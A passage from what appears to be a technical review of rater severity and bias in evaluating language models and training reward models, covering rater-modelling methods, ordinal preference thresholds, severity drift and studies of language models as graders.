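Disagreements between raters can cancel out across criteria, so they don't always show up in a single severity number. The first expert accepted 54% of answers as locating the mistake, and the second accepted 48%. For correct next steps, the first accepted 83% and the second 87%.

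The model's estimates also reversed the order of difficulty seen in the raw grades. The estimated success rates were 19% for identifying mistakes and 50% for providing guidance, but both experts said the tutor identified the mistake in more than half of the exchanges and provided guidance in only about 40%. The model's figures apply to questions with too little information, which made up only about 5% of the sample. For questions with enough information, the estimated rate for identifying mistakes is still only about 22%. The two experts were so close in severity that rater effects can't explain the reversal, so it needs another explanation before developers treat identifying mistakes as the tutor's main weakness.

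### Confusion matrices for the raters

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) compared rater modelling with majority voting on four datasets. Its method, also called STABLEVAL, gives each rater a confusion matrix, as the Dawid–Skene model does. It then averages each response's credit over the possible true grades instead of choosing the most likely one. If a response has a 10% chance of being incorrect, 30% of being partly correct and 60% of being correct, its credit is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75. A system's score is the average credit of its responses.

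To measure stability, Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly recalculated the rankings with random subsets of raters. The last two columns of the table show how many places a system's rank typically varied.

| Dataset | Systems | Raters | Labels | Ranks changed by STABLEVAL | Variation, majority vote | Variation, STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 6,710 | 0 | 0.259 | 0.197 |
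| ConvAbuse (abusive conversations) | 2 | 8 | 9,571 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 2,859 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 78 | 5 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

On MT-Bench, two raters agreed on only 53% of judgments. Modelling the raters changed the scores and made the ranking more stable, but the order stayed the same. Vicuna, an open chatbot, remained in fourth place even though its score rose from 0.48 to 0.62.

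How ties were counted affected the ranking more than the rater model did. The MT-Bench raters had chosen the better of two answers or declared a tie, and Bonagiri and colleagues converted these choices into labels of correct, partly correct and incorrect. When they counted ties as wins, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of GPT-4. The conversion also makes an answer's label depend on the answer it was compared with. A mediocre answer may win against a weak one and lose against a strong one, and the rater model would treat those two labels as disagreement about the same answer.

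Ranks changed only in the smallest dataset, in which two experts graded 39 medical summaries and disagreed about 12. With two raters, a disagreement leaves no majority, so the baseline ranking partly depends on how the analyst breaks ties. The top two systems swapped places, but one had only five summaries and the other six. They were 0.05 apart under majority voting, and raising one summary by one level would have added 0.1 to the score of the system with five. Since STABLEVAL's ranking was also less stable here, there is little reason to prefer it.

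### Other changes and null results

A ranking can also change because the statistical model assumes a particular bias. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) reanalysed MT-Bench using GPT-4's judgments instead of people's. Their model corrects for an answer's position and length, and for the judge's preference for models from its own company. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered roughly one pair of systems in ten differently.

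The judge's estimated preference for its own family of models was 0.41 logits. Removing this preference should lower that family's scores, so it is puzzling that the largest upward corrections went to what the paper calls provider-affiliated models. The other corrections may have outweighed this one. A more serious problem is that if GPT-4 is the only judge, its grades can't show whether it favours OpenAI's models or whether those models are better.

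In preregistered analyses, Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity changes a ranking of language models as essay graders. Here the models were the raters, and they were ranked by their agreement with human scores. The correction made several neighbouring models swap places, but randomly shuffling the corrections between model families produced swaps at least as large. The severity adjustment therefore had no demonstrable effect on the ranking, even though the models differed widely in severity. The same shuffling test would be a useful check on the summarisation results.

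*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), which evaluated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, also reached the same conclusions with a more careful model. Experts scored three AI counsellors from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. An ordinal mixed model, which treats the scores as ordered categories, supported the direction of the original results. A minimal version of a GPT counsellor scored lower than the other two on every outcome, and those two didn't differ significantly.

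Sometimes adjusting for rater severity would change little. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) recalculated the rankings of image generators with 50 random subsets of raters for each panel size. With four raters, the rankings for every skill already correlated above 0.8 with those from the full panel. A few harsh raters therefore probably did not determine the overall order, although closely ranked generators could still swap places.

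*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examined eight systems that generate emojis for sentences and found that their ranking depended heavily on who the raters were. Removing one of the three raters changed the winner in two of three cases. The correlations between pairs of raters' rankings were −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07, so there was almost no shared ranking to recover.

Much of this disagreement came from different tastes. Each additional emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, but had no clear effect on the third's. In a mixed model with a term for each rater's overall level, the average effect was 0.16 points. A correction for severity subtracts each rater's overall level, which makes harsh and lenient raters comparable but doesn't change how each rater ranks the systems, so it could not have made these three agree.

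The choice of raters can matter in a similar way on SummEval, the dataset of 1,600 summaries. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, quality estimates from seven of the larger language models correlated at 0.41 with those from all eight human raters, but at 0.69 with those from the three experts alone. Both sets of human estimates were already corrected for severity, so the difference probably reflects how experts and crowdworkers judged the summaries, or how much random error their grades contained.

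### Evidence of greater accuracy

The clearest evidence that adjustment can improve a ranking comes from simulations. Bonagiri and colleagues simulated six systems and varied the raters. The table shows the mean squared error of the systems' scores, multiplied by 1,000, and the accuracy of their ranking.

| Simulated condition | Error, majority vote | Error, STABLEVAL | Ranking accuracy, majority vote | Ranking accuracy, STABLEVAL |
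|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels per response | 4.78 | 5.71 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 40% of raters strict | 3.65 | 2.60 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 40% of raters adversarial | 8.42 | 5.54 | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Adjustment improved the scores much more than the rankings when many raters were strict or adversarial. Strict raters probably lowered all the systems' scores without changing their order. In the condition where ranking was hardest, ranking accuracy rose only from 96.9% to 97.6%. The standard Dawid–Skene method did equally well there and had lower score errors than STABLEVAL in every condition. Modelling the raters is therefore more useful for estimating what share of answers is acceptable than for finding out which system is best.

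In simulations, Katoch and colleagues found larger gains when systems faced an unbalanced mix of opponents and judges. They tested 30 systems under six comparison schedules, with 50 trials for each configuration. In almost all settings, their corrected model came closer to the true ranking than simple averages did. On some unbalanced schedules, simple averages stopped improving as samples grew and remained much less accurate than the corrected model. Real judges may have biases that the model leaves out, so these results show only how much a suitable correction could help. It is hard to know whether a correction is suitable, as the puzzling MT-Bench corrections show.

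MENTAT, a question set for testing language models on psychiatric practice, offers a rare check against real judgments. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wanted an answer key for 57 questions about triage and documentation, where several answers can be reasonable. Eight clinicians scored the five possible answers to each question from 0 to 100, providing 657 sets of scores.

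Lamparth and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons between pairs of answers and fitted this model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = offset + slope × (β_i − β_j)

Here P is the probability that a clinician scores answer i above answer j, and β is an answer's latent quality. The clinician's slope measures how sharply they separate good answers from bad ones. If two answers differ by 1 in latent quality, a clinician with no offset prefers the better one 62% of the time with a slope of 0.5 and 88% of the time with a slope of 2.

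Converting scores to comparisons removes differences in severity, because a clinician who scores every answer 20 points lower still puts the answers in the same order. The offset in the formula therefore doesn't measure severity. It favours whichever answer comes first in the pair, which makes it hard to interpret as a lasting trait of the clinician.

With offsets and slopes, the answer each question's writer considered best always ranked in the top three, whereas without them it ranked last for at least one question. This is some evidence that the adjustment improves accuracy, because the writers' choices didn't come from the statistical model. But the comparison depends on the worst result among 57 questions, so one or two questions could explain the difference. Some of the clinicians had also written questions, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the measure isn't ideal. It also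 tests the answer key, and a better key doesn't necessarily change which language model scores highest.

A comparable test for the summarisation systems would need judgments that don't depend on how raters use a seven-point scale. New raters could compare summaries from T5 and the leading human-feedback model side by side, without knowing which system wrote which. If they usually preferred the human-feedback summaries, their choices would support the adjusted ranking independently of the original grades.

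## Rater severity in the labels that train reward models

A reward model is a language model that scores responses as people would. Developers use its scores to train other AI systems, so distortions in the human labels can affect how those systems behave. Most labels are either a grade for one response or a preference between two responses to the same prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators graded each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other criteria, then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie.

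Training adjusts the reward model to make a loss as small as possible. For grades, the loss is usually the squared error. For preferences, it usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two rewards:

loss for a grade = (grade − r(response))²

loss for a preference = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

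Here r is the reward, which also depends on the prompt, and σ converts log-odds into a probability.

### How harshness turns into low reward

Away from the ends of the scale, a grade is roughly the response's quality minus the rater's severity, plus random error. Squared error is smallest when the reward model predicts the average grade for each kind of response, so it learns

reward = quality − average severity of the raters who graded such responses

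The reward model takes only the text as input, so it can learn rater severity only where severity correlates with some feature of the text. If doctors grade all the medical answers and are one point harsher than the people who grade everything else, the model gives medical answers a reward one point lower than equally good answers on other topics.

The effect of rater severity depends on how developers use the rewards. Lowering every medical reward by one point doesn't change which answer to a medical question scores highest. The most successful training method that Wang and colleagues tested samples four responses to each prompt and compares their rewards, so a penalty common to all four cancels out. But they also recommend using grade-trained reward models to filter training data with an absolute cutoff, which would discard good medical answers because of the doctors' harshness.

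Rater severity does more damage when it correlates with which system produced the response. Suppose harsh raters mostly graded responses from system B, which often uses bulleted lists. The reward model may learn to give lists a lower reward, even when comparing two answers to the same question. Training would then steer the new system away from lists because of how raters were assigned.

When responses are assigned to raters at random, average severity is about the same for every kind of response, so severity mostly adds noise. If severity has a standard deviation of half a grade and other random error has one of a full grade, the variance of a single grade rises from 1 to 1.25, and the developer needs about 25% more labels for the same precision.

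### Why severity cancels in a comparison

When one rater compares responses A and B, the same severity lowers both perceived qualities:

(θ_A − α_j) − (θ_B − α_j) = θ_A − θ_B

When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the rater's severity, α_j, cancels out, even if the rater is harsher on some topics than on others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that raters compare biased evaluations of the two responses. Only the part of the bias that differs between the responses can affect the choice.

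Preferences that a developer calculates from grades are less well protected against rater severity. If different raters graded A and B, the calculated preference partly reflects the difference in their severity. Even if one rater graded both, severity affects how often the two grades are equal. Consider responses of quality 2 and 3 in the cumulative probit model. A rater with cutpoints at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 gives them the same grade in 66% of cases, usually a 5. A harsher rater whose cutpoints are all one unit higher gives them the same grade in 32% of cases. Equal grades yield no preference, so the conversion loses about twice as many of the lenient rater's comparisons.

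In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models performed comparatively poorly when trained on preferences converted from grades. They suggest that two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even if one is preferable. In their data, the preference labels favoured one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

### Thresholds return with ties and degrees of preference

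A rater who can declare a tie needs a threshold for how large a difference has to be. If rater j's threshold is t_j, and d is the true difference in quality between A and B, then

P(A is better) = σ(d − t_j)

P(B is better) = σ(−d − t_j)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. For a difference of 0.5 logits, a rater with a threshold of 0.1 declares a tie in 5% of cases, and a rater with a threshold of 1 in 44%.

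Banning ties doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the second rater has to choose and picks at random whenever the responses seem equal. A reward model that ignores this will underestimate the difference between the responses. By the formula in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), a true difference of 0.5 logits would be estimated as 0.40, and a difference of 2 as 1.67. The better response would still get the higher reward, but rewards would be too close together for the kinds of prompts that hesitant raters labelled.

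Degrees of preference, such as "slightly better" and "much better", add more thresholds, and raters can place these very differently. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, annotators chose between "slightly", "clearly" and "much" better. One annotator used "much better" in 5.2% of comparisons and another in 62.6%. Differences in the videos they compared could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it.

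Such habits affect training whenever developers use the strength of a preference. One method multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, with the largest weight for the strongest preference. The average weight would be 1.7 for the first *WorldJen* annotator's labels and between 2.3 and 2.6 for the second's, so the second annotator would have more influence just for using stronger words. Some developers discard weak preferences instead. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's training merged the top two of four degrees of preference and dropped the other two. This would discard more labels from annotators who avoid strong words.

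### An ordinal reward model with shared thresholds

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replace such fixed weights with thresholds that the reward model learns from the data. Their labels run from −3 (B is much better) through 0 to 3 (A is much better). In the symmetric version of the model, with s = r(A) − r(B),

P(A is better by at least k levels) = σ(s − ζ_k)

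P(B is better by at least k levels) = σ(−s − ζ_k)

for k = 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the probability of each label. With thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and a reward difference of 1, the model predicts that A is slightly better in 24% of cases, better in 26% and much better in 12%. It predicts a label of 0 in 20% and a preference for B in 18%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed label.

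Training updates the rewards and thresholds together. It needs a penalty on large thresholds because, once the reward model predicts every training label correctly, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always reduces the loss. Without the penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

The formula has no subscript for the rater, so all raters share these thresholds, and the symmetric model has just three for the whole dataset. One of the two training datasets, HelpSteer2, could not have supported separate thresholds for each rater, because its preference labels are rounded averages of the three most similar annotations for each pair. Annotators could not choose a tie, so a label of 0 usually means that they disagreed.

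Afsharrad and colleagues compared their approach with three methods that use fixed numbers for each degree of preference. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, a reward model is correct when it gives the better of two responses the higher score. The table shows the percentage correct, averaged over three base models and two training datasets.

| How training uses the degree of preference | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
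|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Fixed margins between rewards | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Fixed weights on the loss | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Fixed probabilities as soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The symmetric model has the best averages, but it beat the strongest fixed method in only 7 of the 12 individual comparisons, and each result comes from one random seed. In a test with deliberately corrupted labels, the RewardBench score was 84.3 with clean labels, 80.8 with 75% of the labels corrupted, and 84.6 with all of them corrupted. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be as large as the advantage in the table.

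The mistakes were also smaller. On RewardBench, the worse response in misranked pairs outscored the better one by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Part of this reduction may only reflect a smaller reward scale, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps the rewards small.

The corruption test doesn't show that the method can handle rater severity or centrality. Afsharrad and colleagues say it simulates annotators who consistently use the wrong thresholds, but they move each label up or down one level at random. A real rater who exaggerates would do so in the same way every time.

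Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, train a reward model that gives each response a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. Training on preferences makes the preferred response more likely to get the higher grade. They point out that the distribution can have two peaks when annotators disagree. But this model has no rater terms either, so the distribution doesn't show whether the lower peak comes from a flaw in the response or from harsh raters.

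### Adding thresholds for each rater

Giving each rater their own thresholds takes one more subscript. If A is the response shown first, then

P(rater j prefers A by at least k levels) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − b_j − t_jk)

P(rater j prefers B by at least k levels) = σ(r(B) − r(A) + b_j − t_jk)

The thresholds t_jk increase with k, and b_j is the rater's bias towards the second response. Setting b_j to zero makes the thresholds symmetric, so that swapping the responses only reverses the label. Rater j then has three thresholds to estimate on a seven-level scale, or two on a six-level scale without ties, where the first threshold is zero.

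Symmetry is a reasonable assumption if the software shuffles the order of the responses. Without shuffling, it may be impossible to tell a position bias from a real difference in quality. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether annotators favoured the later response or whether stronger systems had written more of the second responses. An analyst who keeps b_j in such a case can set its average to zero, which attributes the overall imbalance to the responses.

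This model doesn't need a constraint on average severity, because severity has already cancelled out. As with grades, the analyst still has to fix the zero point and, if raters can differ in consistency, the unit.

The table shows how precisely a rater's labels determine two thresholds on the six-level scale, assuming that the rewards are known, the true difference is always one logit, and the thresholds are at 1 and 2.5.

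| Labels from the rater | Standard error, "slightly better" to "better" | Standard error, "better" to "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 320 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

If the upper threshold varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, partial pooling gives a rater's own data about half the weight after 20 labels and 80% after 80. Many projects collect fewer labels per rater. *Command A* (2025) describes human evaluations in which an average of 65 annotators shared 800 comparisons, or about 12 each if every comparison had one annotator. MultiPref, a public dataset that identifies its annotators, is better suited to this kind of estimate because it has an average of 136 judgments from each of 227 people, excluding ties.

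The raters also need to label similar pairs. A reward model can transfer what it learns from one text to another, which helps link raters who never saw the same pair. But if one person labels all the legal questions and often chooses "much better", the data can't show whether that person exaggerates or whether legal answers differ more in quality than other answers.

### Do preferences make better labels than grades?

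Wang and colleagues found hardly any difference between reward models trained on grades and on preferences, although preferences might be expected to work better because rater severity cancels. They used the same 70-billion-parameter base model and matched data. The best model trained only on helpfulness grades scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best trained only on preferences scored 92.7. The preference model needed data on the strength of each preference to do this well; an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which ignores strength, scored 91.5. Training on grades first and preferences second raised the score to 93.7, so the two kinds of label contained partly different information.

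This isn't a strong test of severity. Several annotators labelled each preference task, and Wang and colleagues used the three most similar labels, following the procedure for HelpSteer2's grades. Averaging reduces the effect of severity, and choosing the most similar labels tends to exclude unusual raters. Preferences could have a larger advantage in a dataset with one rater per response.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that lawyers identified the better of two answers more often by comparing them directly than by scoring them with a detailed rubric. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either compared the answers in pairs or scored them. The answer intended to be better won 66.9% of direct comparisons but only 54.2% of comparisons between rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison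 and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

The rubric is a more likely cause of this gap than constant severity. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers of different quality received the same number of points. Constant severity can't explain the gap, because each lawyer who used the rubric for a task scored all three levels.

Length also complicates the result, since the better answer was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. After Yang and colleagues lengthened the weaker answers, lawyers re-evaluated 300 pairs, and the win rate of the best answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. That would leave a win rate of about 57%, not far above the rubric's 54.2%, although length may have influenced the rubric scores too. Yang and colleagues didn't train reward models on either kind of label.

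Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found a smaller advantage for comparisons among art experts who both graded and compared the same Chinese paintings. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from grades. Constant severity can't explain this gap either, because the measure uses only each expert's ranking. For each criterion, each expert saw a painting in about 24 comparisons but graded it only once. The advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. They still used grades that the experts agreed on to put the final scores on a scale from 1 to 5, since comparisons alone can't show whether the best painting in a set is good.

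Recording how strongly a rater prefers one response over another may help more than the choice between grades and comparisons. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* reports that replacing two-way labels with five-level labels raised the RewardBench accuracy of two small reward models, from 76.7% to 81.0% for one and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. But a larger reward model generated all these labels, so the experiments included no differences between human raters.

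The underlying theory assumes that raters' errors cancel out, so that labels are correct on average for every pair. Personal thresholds violate this assumption if the people who labelled a topic all tend to exaggerate. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. This might bring their thresholds closer together, but they may find it hard to judge what share of people would prefer a response.

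### Correcting labels first or learning rater terms jointly

A developer can correct grades for rater severity before training by fitting one of the models from the earlier sections and using its quality estimates as labels. This works with any training software, and the developer can inspect the corrections first. But the raters must have enough graded responses in common to compare their severity, and ordinary training then ignores the uncertainty in the estimates.

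Filtering out unreliable raters is a cruder way to correct labels, and it can change the average severity of the pool. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that more consistent annotators rated content an average of 13 points more harmful on a scale from 0 to 100. In small samples, removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper leaves open whether such filtering improves reward models.

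The alternative is to add each rater's severity to the reward model's loss:

loss = (grade − r(response) + α_j)²

After training, the developer discards the severities, α_j, and keeps only the reward. During training, the text of the responses helps to separate harsh raters from weak responses, even if each response has only one grade. The severities still need a constraint, such as an average of zero, and the raters need to grade similar material. Lamparth and colleagues treated their clinicians' offsets and slopes similarly, limiting the slopes to between 0.5 and 2 and omitting both terms from the final preference probabilities.

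Two recent studies give some support to joint training, though neither corrects for severity. Afsharrad and colleagues added thresholds to reward models after training. These models predicted the exact degree of preference in at most 16.1% of test cases, compared with 29.7% when the model learned rewards and thresholds together.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a system on preferences without a separate reward model. It adds one number per annotator for that person's bias towards an attribute such as length. On MultiPref, this correction removed about half of the increase in response length that ordinary DPO caused. The paper also proves that comparisons reveal only how annotators' biases differ from one another, so the developer has to decide how much of the shared preference counts as bias.

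Their results show that in joint training, if each annotator has a completely separate bias term, the average bias changes more slowly than a single shared term would, by a factor equal to the number of annotators. Severity terms could have a similar problem, in which case the reward model could fit harsh grades to features of the text before the severity terms adjust.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), the closest experiment on severity, corrects for it after training. It takes a reward model trained on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and fits an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 people. Partially pooling these numbers reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Accuracy at choosing the better response stayed at 68.3%, because an offset and a positive slope can't change the order of a person's predicted ratings.

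Raj also used the corrected rewards to train a system. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the system moved far enough from its starting point, but the corrected one did not. This is weak evidence for correcting severity, because this kind of training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original system. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change the best solution, and multiplying them by a positive number has the same effect as changing the weight of the penalty. The improvement is therefore more likely to come from the slopes or the training process than from the offsets, which represent severity.

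*CHARM* (2025) addresses a different kind of bias, in which reward models score certain systems' responses too highly. It uses those systems' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, to build new preference pairs to offset the bias. This raised one reward model's score on the chat part of RM-Bench by 5.2 points, and a system trained with a corrected reward model gained 2.4 points on a test of following instructions.

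No published experiment appears to show that correcting labels for rater severity improves a reward model or the system trained with it. Researchers could test this with PRISM and MultiPref, which identify their annotators. On PRISM, they could train otherwise identical reward models on raw ratings, on corrected ratings, and with severity terms estimated jointly with the model. On MultiPref's preferences, they could test jointly estimated thresholds. They could then repeat the PRISM comparison on a subset in which harsh raters graded most responses of one type. Correction should help mainly in that subset, and new raters could test this by comparing responses side by side.

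## When severity depends on what is being graded

A severity correction assumes that a rater who is one logit harsher than average on one response is one logit harsher on every response. But a rater may be strict about accuracy and relaxed about style, dislike the way one system writes, or grow harsher as the week goes on. When severity depends on what a rater is grading, statisticians speak of an interaction, and the Rasch formula needs one more term:

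log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α_j − τ_k − φ_jm

Here φ_jm (phi) is rater j's extra severity towards category m, which can be a criterion, a system or a topic. A rater with an overall severity of 0.3 and a φ of 0.4 for system B grades B's responses with a severity of 0.7.

The φ values average zero across categories for each rater, which separates them from overall severity. They also average zero across raters for each category, so the interaction describes only how raters differ from one another. A dislike of system B that all raters share still counts as lower quality.

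### A dislike that looks like harshness

Suppose systems A and B both have a quality of 1, and most raters have a severity of 0 towards both. Rater W also has a severity of 0 towards A but is one logit harsher on B, which often answers in bulleted lists. If the other raters' grades determine the quality estimates, a severity-only model estimates W's severity as roughly the average of W's severities towards A and B, weighted by how many responses W graded from each system.

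| Share of W's grades that went to B | Estimated severity of W | Quality of A implied by W's corrected grades | Quality of B implied by W's corrected grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, W looks like an ordinary harsh rater, and no one could detect the dislike of B from W's grades. The correction happens to give the right answer for B, but it would fail if W graded anything from A. In the last row, W looks almost neutral.

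Whenever W grades both systems, W's corrected grades put A one logit ahead. Riley and colleagues advise having the same rater grade all the systems' outputs for an input. Doing so cancels severity but does not remove this error, which can be detected only from other raters' grades.

### Differential rater functioning

When a rater's severity changes with the group or condition being graded, psychometricians call it differential rater functioning. One way to look for it is to estimate φ and divide it by its standard error, the statistic that *DRIVE-T* (2025) gives for interactions between raters and examinees. Another is to estimate a rater's severity separately in each condition and compare the results. This works only if the estimates use the same zero point, which the 19 separate fits of the summarisation data did not guarantee.

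To test whether a rater's severity differs between categories, the rater must have graded responses from each category, and other raters must have graded the same responses so that the model can estimate how good they were. Even then, with the thresholds from the earlier examples, a rater would have to grade about 80 responses of quality 1 from each of two systems for an 80% chance of detecting a half-logit difference in severity. For responses of quality 3, the rater would have to grade more than 300 from each system. In the summarisation data, each rater gave only about 22 ratings per system.

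Testing every combination also produces false alarms. With 15 raters and 19 systems there are 285 terms, and about 14 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Partial pooling reduces this problem.

A rater can also be harsher or more lenient than usual with an individual response. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* includes a term for this, with a separate variance for each rater that measures how much their severity changes from one response to the next. Estimating this variance requires grades on several criteria, because if a rater gives a response only one grade, their reaction to that response can't be separated from random error.

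The paper applies the model to ratings from 100 people, who each smelled ten odours from a set of 58 and rated them for pleasantness, warmth, familiarity and edibility. Adding interactions reduced WAIC from 11,159 to 9,660 over 4,000 ratings, a very large improvement. But interactions between raters and odours were added at the same time as interactions between scales and odours, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the first kind. People also probably disagree more about smells than about whether a summary is accurate.

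### Drift and order effects

Drift is a change in a rater's severity over time. If a rater grades all of system A's responses in the first week and all of B's in the second, and becomes half a logit harsher in between, B will look half a logit worse than it should relative to A. Mixing the systems throughout the schedule prevents this. To measure drift, the evaluator can repeat anchor responses, or give the rater some responses each week that other raters have graded.

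*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* models a rater's severity in each period as dependent on their severity in the period before. This partially pools the estimates over time, so if a rater graded little in one week, the estimate for that week also uses information from the neighbouring weeks.

Severity can also depend on the previous response. In the odour model, a rater's severity towards the current odour shifts by ρ times the previous odour's latent value. With a ρ of 0.3, a response that follows one of quality 2 is graded as if it were 0.6 logits worse. If system B's answer always came after system A's, B would be graded more harshly the better A's answers were. Shuffling the order turns this bias into noise.

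These sequence effects mattered little in the odour data. Adding them lowered WAIC by only 14 more points, and although some raters' estimates of ρ exceeded 1 in absolute value, their intervals included zero. The practice effect was clearer, with raters' average discrimination rising by about 28% between the first odour and the eighth or ninth. This supports starting each rater with a few practice responses. Ten odours are too few to show what happens after hours of grading.

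### Nine language models on a human scale

Language models are convenient for studying interactions because they can grade every item. Sachdeva and Boudol compared their nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 11,143 people who had together answered the same ten hate speech questions about 50,070 comments. They fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at values estimated from the human answers, then placed the models on the resulting scale.

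The study concerns the labelling of comments written by people, not the judging of AI outputs. As in the DICES analysis, high numbers mean harm, so a "severe" rater is slower to flag it. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B.

A single severity score for each model hid differences between questions. Of the 90 interactions between models and questions, 30 were significant. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally less likely to call one dehumanising, violent or genocidal. The thresholds for those last three questions were badly disordered. About 65% of people found a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. People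 and models agreed that a comment describing violence against disabled people was violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models considered it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally.

Severity also depended on whom a comment targeted, with 82 of 126 interactions significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily.

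The question terms came from 70 comments and the target terms from 5,990, so much smaller effects could reach significance in the target analysis. The counts therefore don't show that models are more sensitive to the target than to the question. Both counts are still well above the 9 and 13 or so that chance would produce even with a lenient 10% test. The terms also measure departures from human judgment, so if the human raters underestimated hostility towards Muslims, a model that recognised it would appear biased.

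Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models less likely to flag comments, and the change was significant for the four with the lowest general capability scores. In the worst case, the odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent answers fell by almost half.

### Ten language models grading essays

*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) used a fully crossed design, in which two certified examiners and ten older language models graded the same 120 pieces of Mandarin writing by 30 American students, on a scale from 0 to 6. Severity for overall quality ranged from −0.81 logits for one examiner to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0.

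The table shows the severities of both examiners and four of the models on three criteria. Each has a standard error of about 0.11.

| Rater | Task completion | Delivery | Language use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1 | −0.51 | −0.35 | −0.63 |
| Examiner 2 | −0.36 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.30 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT 4o | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

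DeepSeek V3 was lenient on task completion and harsh on language use, a shift of 0.84 logits relative to the rest of the panel. Gemini 1.5 shifted in the opposite direction. Subtracting a single overall severity would leave DeepSeek V3's grades too high on task completion and too low on language use. *Judging the Judges* describes a similar case in English writing, where a language model matched a human expert's overall severity but was more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions.

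In both the hate speech and the Mandarin study, the models tended to be more critical of the text than people were, but this counts as low severity in the first study and high severity in the second. Two examiners are too few to generalise from, and one of them had supplied the models with scoring examples, so the models weren't fully independent of the human grades.

### Favouring related systems

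When a language model grades other language models, the most worrying interaction is between rater and system. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Who Judges Matters*, using judges from four model families. Each judge compared responses from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments across all judges. No judge graded its own responses, so the study tested whether judges favoured other models from their own family.

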